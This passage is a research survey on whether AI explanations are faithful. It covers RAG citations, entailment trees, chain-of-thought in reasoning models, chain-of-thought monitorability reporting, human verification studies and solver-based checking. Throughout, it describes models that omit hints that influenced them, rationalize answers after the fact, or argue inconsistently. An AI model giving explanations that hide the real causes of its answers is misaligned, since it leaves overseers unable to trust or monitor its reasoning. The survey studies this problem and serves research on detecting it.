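Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control in which they changed nothing. The control exposed a problem with using documents that the model had already cited. The new answers cited these documents somewhere in the answer 100% of the time without a planted phrase, and 79% to 90% of the time with one. For retrieved documents that the model had not cited for the claim, planting a phrase moved the citation in 2.9% to 14.8% of cases, depending on the dataset.

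In one of their examples, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After they added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a summary of a different Batman story, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, even though the article was still available and still supported the answer. This shows that a few matching words can determine which source a model cites, but it doesn't prove that the model ignored the article when it first answered.

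Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search models trained from Qwen2.5-7B with rewards for correct answers. These models moved their citations about as often as the original model did, so the training did not make their citations noticeably more faithful. The experiment could have detected a change of about seven points, but not a much smaller one.

Experiments on a model's internal activity give some further support for the word-matching explanation. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) swapped parts of Llama-3.1-8B's internal activity between runs with a relevant document and runs with an irrelevant one. Citation depended heavily on whether the same name, such as "Uganda", appeared in both the document and the question. Strengthening the parts of the model involved restored more than 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on the answers. Adding a citation and producing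 the answer therefore seem to be partly separate processes, at least in this small model on simple factual questions.

In law, a model may cite a rule that has little influence on its verdict. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, kept the facts of a case the same but changed the legal authority the model had to apply, such as the right to private life or the ban on torture. Across seven models and four datasets, models cited the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of their explanations. On European human rights cases and US Supreme Court cases, changing the authority changed the verdict only 30.0% to 76.7% of the time.

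An unchanged verdict can still be faithful, because the same facts can violate both rights or neither. In another of the datasets, Sadhu and colleagues replaced only the name of a precedent, and the answer changed at most 21.7% of the time. That may be reasonable, since the remaining text could be enough to identify the right answer. The authority did have some influence. On one set of human rights questions, changing it altered 31.0% to 58.6% of verdicts, while only rewording the question altered 13.8% to 23.3%.

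## Does a valid tree show why the model gave its answer?

EntailmentWriter's trees can't show why a model gave its answer, because Dalvi and colleagues include the answer in the input. Even a valid tree is a justification after the fact.

A tree built for another model's answer has the same problem, and it may even support a wrong answer. When Tafjord and colleagues asked an early version of Entailer to prove the three wrong options for each of 1,313 exam questions, it wrote a proof for all 3,939. Ribeiro and colleagues left for future work the opposite task of explaining why a false hypothesis is false.

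A tree explains an answer only if the answer depends on the tree. Researchers have tried two ways to arrange this. Selection-Inference takes its answer from the last conclusion it derives. Entailer builds a tree for every answer option and picks the option with the best tree.

### Selection-Inference

*Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) splits each reasoning step between two calls to a language model. In the selection call, the model receives the question and all the facts, and picks a few facts. In the inference call, it receives only those facts and writes what follows from them. The program adds this conclusion to the facts and repeats the process for a fixed number of steps. The last conclusion is the answer. The system is not given a hypothesis, so it has to reach an answer itself.

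In the selection call, the model scores how likely each available fact is to come next, and the program takes the one with the highest score. The model doesn't write anything in this call because it often made up facts when it was free to write.

In one example, the system is asked what colour Greg is. The facts include that Greg is a lion, Brian is a lion and Brian is white. The system first selects the two facts about Brian and infers that lions are often white. It then combines this with the fact that Greg is a lion and concludes that Greg is white. One white lion is poor evidence about lions in general, but a reader can see that the answer is based on it.

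On ten sets of logic problems, a model with 7 billion parameters got 58.75% right with this method, 41.32% with an ordinary chain of thought and 2.94% when it answered directly. The 2.94% exaggerates the gain over direct answers, because the model had to produce the exact wording of the answer. When it only had to choose from a list of options, it got 57.31% right without writing any reasoning.

### Keeping the question away from the answer

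In *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, Creswell and Shanahan (2022) trained separate models for selection and inference, and a third, the halter, that determines when to stop. After each step, the halter checks whether the question and the latest conclusion are enough for an answer. If they are, a second call receives only the conclusion and the answer options, and picks the option that matches best. Without the question, this call can't easily answer from memory. If the system runs out of steps, it answers "Unknown".

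They tested this on a version of EntailmentBank that includes the question and the options but not the correct answer. They also tested models that write the whole proof in one pass, with and without the halter.

| System | Correct answers, no distractors | Correct answers, with distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Proof and answer in one output | 64.6% | 7.8% |
| EntailmentWriter, extended to write an answer | 50.0% | 35.0% |
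| One-pass proof, then halter | 78.5% | 60.3% |
| One-pass proof, then halter, with search | 82.9% | 76.2% |
| Selection-Inference, then halter | 72.4% | 55.9% |
| Selection-Inference, then halter, with search | 83.2% | 72.9% |

Working in steps did not make the answers more accurate. The one-pass model was about as accurate as Selection-Inference with a halter and a search for the best proof when there were no distractors, and slightly more accurate when there were. But the one-pass model's proofs used made-up facts on 18% of the questions without distractors and 40% of those with them, compared with at most 1% for Selection-Inference. The one-pass model also had the question as input when it wrote its final conclusion, so it could have put the answer there without deriving it.

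Creswell and Shanahan tested whether the answers depended on the supplied facts by replacing them with the facts for a different question. Selection-Inference then got 9.4% of the answers right, the extended EntailmentWriter 23.0%, and the model that writes a proof and an answer together 30.0%. Selection-Inference's low score is weaker evidence that it relied on the facts than it seems, because guessing among four options would give about 25%, and Selection-Inference probably scored lower because it could answer "Unknown".

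Their test on ProofWriter's true-or-false puzzles is more convincing. They removed the facts and kept the rules, which should have made a proof impossible. The model that writes a proof and an answer together was still right 61.2% of the time, compared with 65.4% with the facts, so its answers can't have depended much on valid proofs. Selection-Inference fell from 78.3% to 29.5% because it answered "Unknown" on 69.7% of the puzzles. Nearly all its other answers were right, though, so the rules alone may have revealed some of the answers.

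### Entailer

Entailer turns each answer option into a hypothesis, tries to prove each one, and chooses the one with the highest-scoring tree. TREEWISE, a later system, chooses its answers the same way.

Each sentence in an Entailer tree can get one score for the model's direct confidence that it is true and another for how well its premises support it. Entailer uses the higher score, and it breaks a premise down further only if doing so raises that premise's score. For example, the model was not confident that a suit of armour conducts electricity, but it was confident that armour is made of metal and that metals conduct electricity. The tree can change the answer here because it gives the option more support than the model's direct confidence did. The model was already confident that Jupiter is the largest planet in the Solar System, so a tree adds little, but Entailer still has to build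 one.

Tafjord and colleagues compared Entailer with asking the same model directly how likely each option was. On 500 science questions, both methods got 75.2% right. On 557 questions about how one quantity affects another, Entailer got 75.4% right and the direct method 74.1%. Requiring a tree didn't reduce accuracy, but it didn't clearly improve it either.

They also tried taking whichever answer, direct or tree-based, had the higher confidence. For 16.8% of the questions in the first set and 14.2% in the second, this method chose an answer other than the one with the best tree. Any tree shown with those answers would be a justification after the fact, and it would look the same as the other trees.

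When the answer does come from the tree, a mistake can be easy to find. Tafjord and colleagues examined 51 science questions that Entailer got wrong and the direct method got right. In a third of them, the tree had a false premise. In one tree, the conclusion that desert plants grow closer together follows validly from the premise that plants that lack water are "forced to grow closer together to conserve water". A reader who knows that this premise is false can see where the answer went wrong.

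In another 20%, a premise was nearly the same as the hypothesis. Such a tree may correctly show that the model chose the answer because it already believed the hypothesis, but it doesn't explain why the model believed it.

### Is it enough for the answer to depend on the tree?

Selection-Inference withholds the question from the call that draws conclusions, but the call that selects facts still needs it. Creswell and colleagues imagine that the facts about Greg mention both a white lion and a green one. A reader could see which lion the system used but not why it chose that lion, and the choice determines the answer.

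Likewise, a model biased toward the longest answer option could select facts that lead to that option. Every step might be valid, and replacing a fact might change the answer, but the option's length would not appear in the tree.

Entailer's scores could contain a bias that the winning tree does not show. For example, its model might score premises slightly higher when they support long options. The choice also depends on the trees for the other options. A wrong option can win because Entailer failed to find a good tree for the right one, and a reader who sees only the winning tree would not know this.

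Making the answer depend on the tree therefore meets only part of the requirement for faithfulness, because the tree can accurately show how the system got from its premises to its answer without showing why it used those premises. Both groups call their systems "faithful", but neither uses Jacovi and Goldberg's definition. Tafjord and colleagues mean that the answer follows from the tree, and Creswell and Shanahan mean that the system's computations mirror the definition of a valid argument.

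### Subquestions in separate contexts

One way to look for a hidden influence is to plant one and see whether it changes the answer. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, did this as part of a comparison of three ways to prompt a model:

- **Chain of thought:** The model reasons step by step in one output, then answers.
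- **Subquestions in one output:** The model splits the question into simpler ones and answers them as it goes. To decide whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, it asks when each band formed, and answers 1996 and 2004.
- **Subquestions in separate contexts:** The model writes the subquestions, but a new call answers each one without access to the original question. The subanswers then go into a final call, which answers the original question.

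They used a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3 and 300 questions from each of four datasets.

| | Chain of thought | Subquestions, one output | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to missing reasoning | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer | −21.3 points | −29.1 points | −9.2 points |
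| Change in accuracy when every example's answer is A | −1.2 points | −2.8 points | +2.1 points |
| Average of the two changes | −11.3 points | −16.0 points | −3.6 points |

The first faithfulness test cuts the reasoning off after each step and has the model answer from what remains. If the model gives the same answer after reading only the beginning, the answer probably didn't depend on the rest. A higher score means the answer depended on more of the reasoning.

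In the second test, the model inserts a mistake into one step, rewrites everything after it, and answers again. If the answer stays the same, the model may have been ignoring its reasoning. But the mistake may not have mattered, or the model may have corrected it in a later step, which is more likely with newer models that often check their own work.

The other two tests introduce a bias. In one, the user says a wrong answer is probably correct. In the other, the correct option is A in every example in the prompt but in none of the test questions. Radhakrishnan and colleagues never saw the model mention either bias in the reasoning they read. So if the bias changed the answer, the reasoning left out part of the cause.

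Suggested answers account for almost all the difference in bias between the methods. Suggesting an answer lowered accuracy by 21.3 points when the model used a chain of thought, compared with 16.6 points when it saw worked examples and answered without reasoning.

This test used subquestions rather than entailment trees. The model answered them from memory, without citing premises, and nobody checked whether the final answer followed. But the last two columns isolate one feature of stepwise systems, because both use the same question-and-answer format and differ only in whether the work is split into separate calls. Separate calls added 4.9 points to the share of answers changed by a planted mistake, so most of the gain over chain of thought on that test came from the format. When the prompt suggested an answer, the format alone did worse than chain of thought, and separating the calls cut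 the loss from 29.1 points to 9.2.

The remaining 9.2 points fit the worry about biased selection. The calls that write the subquestions and give the final answer still receive the original question, so a suggestion in it can influence either call. Answering the subquestions in separate calls also lowered accuracy by 3.8 points compared with answering them in one output. One reason may be that the model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense without the original question.

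### Current reasoning models

More recent studies have tested models trained to reason at length before they answer. *Lie to Me* reports that three of these models, QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than comparable models without this training. However, the experiment tested only the effect of suggested answers, on one set of exam questions.

A model's explanation may acknowledge some influences on its answer and omit others. *Lie to Me* also describes a study by Cornish and Rogers, who gave 445 logic puzzles with hints to DeepSeek-R1. The model's responses acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A test that used only harmful hints would have made the model look almost entirely faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports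 that faithfulness also depends on how the prompt presents the cue.

If an explanation leaves out a hint, the rest of its reasoning can still be true. For example, a model might use a suggested answer, check it properly and include only the check in its explanation. That explanation is incomplete, but it could still accurately describe most of what led to the answer.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* looks for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two questions whose answers should differ. For example, it might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the rivers are swapped, with a different argument each time. Either argument could look convincing alone. The same method would work for entailment trees, since a system that can build a convincing tree for both claims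 is not choosing its answer based on the facts.

Reasoning models also make it harder to say which text is the explanation. They write a long chain of thought and then a final answer, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studies how the two can differ in faithfulness. If a user asks such a model for an entailment tree, the tree will normally be part of the final answer. The model may already have reached its conclusion by then, so the tree would be a justification after the fact, even if the model wrote it one step at a time.

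There is still no standard way to compare the faithfulness of current models' chains of thought. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (November 2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure faithfulness differently, and Google DeepMind's safety framework reports do not cover it systematically. Outside researchers have tested 18 frontier models with a common method, which suggests comparisons are possible. None of this work tests entailment trees.

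### Do trees help readers catch wrong answers?

A limited search found no experiment on whether entailment trees with several steps help readers catch wrong answers. Six annotators did compare 100 one-step proofs from Entailer with explanations from another system, Macaw, without knowing which system produced each. They judged that the conclusion clearly followed in over 70% of Entailer's proofs and 34% of Macaw's explanations. But every answer was correct, so the ratings can't show whether the proofs would have helped readers catch a wrong one.

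Some of Entailer's wrong answers come with trees that would be hard to reject. In one tree, the premises that seeds are often found inside fruits and that a strawberry is a kind of fruit lead to the conclusion that seeds are often found inside a strawberry. Both premises are reasonable and the step looks fine, but a strawberry's seeds are on the outside. A reader who didn't know this might trust the answer more after reading the tree.

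The closest test of entailment explanations used only single steps. In *QED* (2020), 354 people used a Wikipedia passage to judge whether a highlighted answer to a question was correct. One group saw only the answer, a second also saw the sentence it came from, and a third saw both along with links between matching phrases. For a question about the Great Pyramid, such a link would show that "it" in "it consists of an estimated 2.3 million blocks" means the pyramid. People wrote the explanations by hand to imitate a system that reasons this way.

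| | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | about 45% | 90.4% |
| Answer and sentence | 47.1% | 92.4% |
| Answer, sentence and links | 49.7% | 90.6% |

(The 45% follows from the group's overall accuracy of 67.5%.) The full explanation helped people catch slightly more wrong answers, and the effect was statistically significant after adjusting for differences between people and questions. The same analysis found that the explanation made people significantly worse at recognising correct answers, although the raw percentage hardly changed. Even with the full explanation, people accepted about half of the wrong answers, although they knew the system was wrong about half the time.

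*QA-NatVer* (2023) tested proofs that a fact-checking system produced for its verdicts. Six people read the proofs without seeing the verdicts and tried to predict them. They succeeded in 90% of cases, compared with 76.9% for proofs from an earlier system. This shows that the proofs made the verdict clear, but a convincing proof of a wrong verdict would also do well on this test.

A diagram of the steps may make errors easier to find. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 students checked solutions to school mathematics problems. Each student saw ten solutions in one of four formats. Nine had a planted error and one was correct.

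| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Interactive pseudocode | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% |

The graph is most like an entailment tree because it shows which values each result depends on. But Zhou and colleagues found no significant difference between the three interactive formats, so most of the graph's advantage over plain text may come from features they all shared, such as a summary of the problem and colour-coded quantities.

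The first column is also hard to interpret, because a student who marked every solution wrong would have scored 90%, better than any of the groups. Finding the faulty step is better evidence, because a student can't do that just by being suspicious. Even so, someone could find most of these errors by checking the arithmetic or rereading the problem, whereas the reader of an entailment tree may have to know whether a premise is true.

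Other studies show that explanations can raise confidence without improving judgement. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, where longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In one task in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), showing people the AI's prediction improved their accuracy, but adding an explanation only made them more confident. In another task, though, people who saw explanations were best at both following correct predictions and overriding wrong ones.

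A fair test of entailment trees would need to include enough correct answers that distrusting every answer lowers a participant's score. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) uses a suitable design to test explanations written in prose. Each participant sees four correct and four incorrect answers and earns 25 cents for each correct judgement. Different groups see different kinds of explanation. Researchers could add one group that sees a tree and another that sees the same sentences as a paragraph, which would separate the effect of structure from the effect of content.

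## Can a single-pass explanation be turned into checked steps afterwards?

A system can let a model reason freely in one pass and look for the structure later, instead of building a tree step by step. A second process works out which earlier statements each step depends on, checks the steps, and repairs or rejects the ones that fail. This works with any model that writes out its reasoning, but the system has to reconstruct the argument before it can check it, and the reconstruction can be wrong.

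### Finding the premises of each step

A chain of thought gives its steps in order but usually doesn't say which earlier steps each one uses. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, add these links to solutions of mathematics problems. They define the premises P of a step s by two conditions:

```
F(s | P) = 1              P is enough to verify s
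F(s | P without p) = 0    for every premise p in P
```

Here F is 1 if someone could verify the step from the given statements and 0 otherwise. The second condition keeps unnecessary statements out of P.

One way to find premises is to ask a model to list all the premises of a step at once. Another is to ask about each earlier step separately, which takes 45 questions for a ten-step solution. The second method was also less precise, because models often included the premises of a premise. With the first method, Llama 3.1 70B found over 96% of the premises in each of the four datasets, while GPT-4o-mini found 69% to 86%.

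A model then checks each step's logic using only that step's premises, as the verifier in NLProofS does. Mukherjee and colleagues limit the input this way because irrelevant text is known to distract models.

The links also help identify accumulation errors, which are steps that follow correctly from an earlier mistake. Suppose a solution multiplies 4 boxes by 12 pencils and gets 46, then halves that to get 23. Once a model has marked the first step as wrong, a program can follow the links and mark the second as an accumulation error. Whoever repairs the solution then knows that only the multiplication went wrong.

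To test the method, Mukherjee and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B solve problems from four datasets. They took 50 solutions with right answers and 50 with wrong answers from each dataset, and had GPT-4o add errors to correct solutions to create more flawed examples. OpenAI's o1-preview labelled the premises and errors. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples and disagreed with its premise labels in 4 and its error labels in 5.

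The table shows how often each model classified a step correctly, first with the full solution so far and then with only the premises it had identified:

| Checker | GSM8K | MATH | Orca-Math | MetaMathQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.6% → 64.5% | 60.2% → 54.9% | 55.1% → 59.2% | 59.5% → 61.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.4% → 81.9% | 69.8% → 75.5% | 63.5% → 72.5% | 69.5% → 76.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 63.1% → 80.6% | 67.5% → 77.3% | 62.5% → 74.4% | 62.2% → 78.5% |
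| GPT-4o | 68.5% → 79.8% | 66.5% → 76.5% | 68.6% → 73.0% | 69.4% → 79.4% |

The results vary more widely than the 6 to 16 point improvement given in the paper's summary, and the smallest model did worse on MATH.

Part of the gain comes from the program that follows the links. On GSM8K solutions with wrong answers, GPT-4o's accuracy on accumulation errors rose from 13.2% to 44.9%, but its accuracy on original errors rose only from 48.2% to 55.1%. Llama 3.1 70B improved more than GPT-4o on original errors, from 60.9% to 75.3%.

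The method also raises more false alarms. On MATH solutions with correct answers, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 96.2% to 77.9%, and GPT-4o's from 98.6% to 91.8%. A system that repairs every flagged step would therefore rewrite some good ones.

### VeriCoT: checking a chain of thought with a solver

In Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, a logic solver does the checking instead of a language model. The system, VeriCoT, goes through a finished chain of thought as follows:

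1. A language model translates the next step into a logical formula.
2. Z3, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together, checks whether the new formula follows from what the system has already established or contradicts it.
3. If it does neither, the language model looks for additional premises in the question, the source document or common knowledge.
4. The step passes if it follows once the system adds these premises. Otherwise it is "ungrounded".

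A step can also fail because it contradicts something established earlier or because the model can't translate it.

In one example, a child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies for benefits, and the question is whether Charlie, born in 2005, qualifies in 2023. One step in the chain is that Charlie is at most 18 that year. The solver can't derive this from his birth year because it has no formula relating ages to birth years. VeriCoT adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year, and the step then passes.

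Feng and colleagues say that if the chain had included "at most 15", this premise would have contradicted it. But the premise only sets an upper limit of 18, which is compatible with being 15 or younger. The step should still fail, but as ungrounded rather than contradictory. A solver tests only the literal content of the formulas, which may be less than a reader takes them to mean.

They tested VeriCoT on chains written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The last row below follows from their other figures:

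| | Logic puzzles (ProofWriter) | Biomedical questions (BioASQ) | Tax law (SARA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains that pass | 45.2% | 25.3% | 15.2% |
| Right answers, all chains | 75.8% | 81.4% | 80.0% |
| Right answers, chains that pass | 94.1% | 84.3% | 87.0% |
| Right answers, chains that fail | about 61% | about 80% | about 79% |

On the logic puzzles, a chain that passes verification is a good sign that the answer is right, but on the biomedical questions, chains that fail lead to the right answer almost as often as chains that pass. Most chains fail in each of the three datasets, so a user who accepted only verified answers would reject many correct ones.

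Nearly all the chains that passed needed added premises. When Feng and colleagues stopped the system from adding them, the pass rates fell to 3.3%, 2.9% and 0.6%. A model rated 84% to 93% of the added common-knowledge premises as acceptable, depending on the dataset, and 87% to 96% of those taken from the question or document as supported by the source.

VeriCoT can also send its findings back to the model, which then rewrites the chain. With only the solver's feedback, pass rates rose to 60.1% on the puzzles, 33.4% on the biomedical questions and 25.2% on tax law. Although more of the reasoning became checkable, the share of right answers hardly changed, going from 75.8% to 74.1% on the puzzles, from 81.4% to 82.0% on the biomedical questions and from 80.0% to 81.4% on tax law.

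Verified chains can also serve as training data. Qwen 2.5 7B got 51.1% of the logic puzzles right after training on verified chains, compared with 47.3% after training on randomly chosen ones. On the biomedical questions, the figures were 79.7% and 78.5%. Feng and colleagues attribute the gains to verified chains having right answers more often. Further training to prefer passing chains over failing ones raised the pass rates by about four points but changed accuracy by less than one point.

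### Filling gaps with a theorem prover

In *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving*, Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024) repair explanations that people wrote. Their system, Explanation-Refiner, combines a language model with Isabelle, a program that checks formal proofs.

The language model translates each sentence into logic and drafts a proof. For example, "A violin is an instrument" becomes the rule "if something is a violin, then it is an instrument". Isabelle checks the proof, and if a step fails, the language model receives that step and revises the explanation. This can repeat up to ten times. The system also removes sentences that the proof doesn't use.

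An example from the team's later work shows the kind of gap this finds. The premise is that a man and a woman are sitting on a park bench, and the hypothesis is that there are people outside. The explanation states only that a man and a woman are at the park. The prover can't complete the proof because it lacks two facts that most readers would supply without noticing, that men and women are people and that a park is outside.

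*Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) presents the later system, Faithful-Refiner, which checks translations more thoroughly and gives the model more detailed feedback. One check tries to prove a falsehood from the translated explanation. If this succeeds, the explanation contradicts itself, and a proof of the hypothesis would be worthless because anything follows from a contradiction.

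These are the shares of explanations that the prover accepted before and after repair, out of 100 from each dataset:

| System and model | e-SNLI | QASC | WorldTree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation-Refiner, GPT-4 | 36% → 84% | 12% → 55% | 2% → 37% |
| Faithful-Refiner, GPT-4o | 39% → 89% | 10% → 79% | 9% → 56% |
| Faithful-Refiner, DeepSeek-V3 | 41% → 95% | 17% → 90% | 7% → 73% |

The starting figures underestimate how many original explanations were valid. When Valentino and colleagues had people translate explanations from the same datasets, about 63%, 25% and 39% were valid, compared with starting figures of 36%, 12% and 2%. Quan and colleagues say that low starting figures often came from syntax errors in the translation, which stopped the prover from finding a proof. Some of the improvement therefore comes from fixing the translation rather than the explanation. When GPT-4 replaced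 Llama 2 70B for the translation only, the share of e-SNLI explanations that the system repaired rose from 7% to 65%.

The newer system's advantage is also uncertain. In the 2025 experiments, Explanation-Refiner reached 26% on QASC and 13% on WorldTree with GPT-4o, well below the 55% and 37% that the 2024 paper reported with GPT-4.

### Trees from scientific papers

In *ARCHE*, ten models turned the introductions of 70 *Nature Communications* papers into reasoning trees, adding any unstated premises. They also had to label each step as deduction, induction (generalising from cases) or abduction (proposing an explanation for an observation).

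The program that checks the trees' form sent back 52.9% of DeepSeek-R1's trees for correction, the lowest share of any model, and 82.9% of Claude Opus 4's, the highest. These figures don't measure validity, because a tree can have the right form and still contain bad inferences.

Three models then voted on whether each step followed. Even after the correction stage, only 28.3% of steps were acceptable on average. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended thinking, reached 41.4%. But a step also counted as wrong if its labels were incorrect, which lowered some scores a lot. GPT-4o scored 15.8% overall, but between 57% and 63% on steps with valid labels, depending on the type of inference.

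Many steps in these papers are inductive or abductive, so their conclusions don't strictly follow from their premises even when the reasoning is good. A solver like the one in VeriCoT would reject these steps unless the system added a premise strong enough to make them deductive.

### Errors of translation

Translation into logic can make a valid step fail the check or an invalid one pass. Lee, Liu and colleagues measured the first problem on EntailmentBank in *Entailment-Preserving First-order Logic Representations in Natural Language Entailment* (2025). They broke the dataset's trees into single steps, translated the sentences into logic and ran a theorem prover. The prover could derive the conclusion in only 2.9% of the steps with GPT-4o's translations, and in 7.4% with those from a T5 model they trained for the task.

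These failures occur partly because textual entailment is looser than logical entailment, and partly because models translate the same idea into logic in different ways. If one sentence about notebook paper becomes `Recyclable(x)` and another becomes `CanBeRecycled(x)`, the prover treats them as unrelated. When the researchers allowed 16 translations of each sentence and accepted any combination that worked, the success rates rose to 13.2% for GPT-4o and 32.8% for their own model, so inconsistent translation explains some of the failures. VeriCoT reduces this problem by giving the model the terms from earlier steps to reuse where possible.

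A bad translation can also cause the checker to flag a correct step. For example, *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026), a paper on checking reasoning about computer programs, reports that the translating model sometimes leaves out a condition established earlier, such as a limit on a variable.

The opposite error, in which a mistranslation lets the solver prove a conclusion that the original sentence doesn't support, is harder to notice because the proof itself is correct. *FOL-Proof* (2026) gives the example "Every student read a book", which can mean that each student read some book or that all of them read the same one. If the writer intended the first meaning but the translation uses the second, the solver can prove that all the students read the same book.

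Quan and colleagues looked for such errors by hand in 100 translations per model from Faithful-Refiner. A common kind was a statement that applied too widely, such as one about all animals that holds only for some. With DeepSeek-V3, they found errors of this kind in 10% of the e-SNLI translations, 25% for QASC and 31% for WorldTree. The prover can't detect them. When the researchers removed the part of the system that looks for them, the errors became more common, but the number of accepted explanations hardly changed. (The sample covered every round of repair, so these are not error rates for the finished explanations.)

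Using another model to check the translation helps only partly. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to look for invented, mistranslated and omitted premises. A manual check of 50 cases found six in which Claude had missed a subtle error, such as one property replacing another.

In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) translate a sentence into logic, back into English and into logic again, then use a solver to test whether the two formulas are equivalent. A mismatch shows that at least one translation changed the meaning. On two Texas legal codes, rules that failed this test showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning as rules that passed. But if the sentence were misread the same way each time, the formulas would match and the test would miss the error.

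### False premises and rewritten reasoning

A system can make almost any invalid step valid by adding a strong enough premise. For example, it is invalid to conclude that notebook paper is made from recycled paper because paper is recyclable. The step would pass if the system added "everything recyclable is made from recycled material", but that premise is false. The error may still be easier to see once it is written down as a premise.

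False statements were rare in the one human check of repaired explanations. Quan and colleagues found them only on QASC, in 2.27% of the explanations repaired with GPT-3.5 and 1.82% of those repaired with GPT-4, or about one explanation each. One false statement was that all tetrapods have four limbs, although snakes are tetrapods. However, all the hypotheses were true, and a system repairing an explanation of a wrong answer is more likely to need a false premise.

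Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, try to expose hidden premises without translating anything into logic. One model answers freely, and another rewrites the answer as a series of states, each listing what the argument has established so far. Every change between states needs a justification, which can be a citation, a computation or a fact given in the problem. Other models then judge whether the justification accounts for the whole change. An unstated assumption should appear as a change that nothing justifies.

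In a test on 95 proofs with planted errors, judges checking individual changes caught 94.7% of the errors, while judges reading the whole proof caught 83.2%. The difference was largest for hidden premises (90.6% against 62.5%), and there was none for arithmetic errors or misapplied theorems. On 185 expert-level problems, Theoria approved 105 answers, of which 91.4% were right. But judges reading whole answers were about as accurate when they approved the same number, so the main benefit is a record that a person can inspect. The method can still miss a misreading of the problem, such as taking "at most" to mean "at least".

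Even a perfectly repaired explanation may not be faithful to the model's original reasoning. The premises that Mukherjee and colleagues identify are enough to verify a step, but the model may not have used them to write it. VeriCoT makes the step about Charlie valid by adding a rule about ages and birth years, but the model may simply have subtracted 2005 from 2023. Quan and colleagues' systems keep the hypothesis fixed and revise the explanation until the prover accepts it, so the final version can be a good argument for the hypothesis without reflecting why anyone first believed it.

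### Checking afterwards or during generation

Checking afterwards adds several model calls per step. Mukherjee and colleagues' method needs about three for each step, to find its premises and check its calculations and logic. With DeepSeek-V3, Faithful-Refiner averaged 9.5 calls to repair an e-SNLI explanation and 25.3 to repair a WorldTree one. A simple stepwise system needs one call per step, but a search like TREEWISE's needs far more.

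SCSearch gives no explanation when it can't derive the hypothesis, but if VeriCoT can't verify a chain, the user still has the answer and the original reasoning, along with a report of which steps failed and why. This is useful if the user treats the chain as unverified, though in VeriCoT's results, unverified chains often led to right answers.

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicTrack*, object that checking afterwards is too late. By then, a user may have read or acted on the faulty reasoning, and an early mistake may have affected everything after it. Withholding the answer until the check is complete solves only the first problem.

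LogicTrack uses a solver to check each step before the model writes the next. If a step scores too low, the model receives a short description of the fault and tries again from that point. On ProofWriter, this raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 54.3% to 79.9%. On FOLIO, another set of logic problems, it cut the share of Gemini 2.5's steps that failed verification from 75.6% to 27.8%, but accuracy fell slightly, from 79.3% to 77.6%.

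These experiments mainly compare against an ordinary, uncorrected chain of thought, so they show that the solver's feedback can help, but not whether it helps more during generation than afterwards. LogicTrack also depends on translation into logic, so even with earlier checking, a formula that misstates the sentence can still pass.
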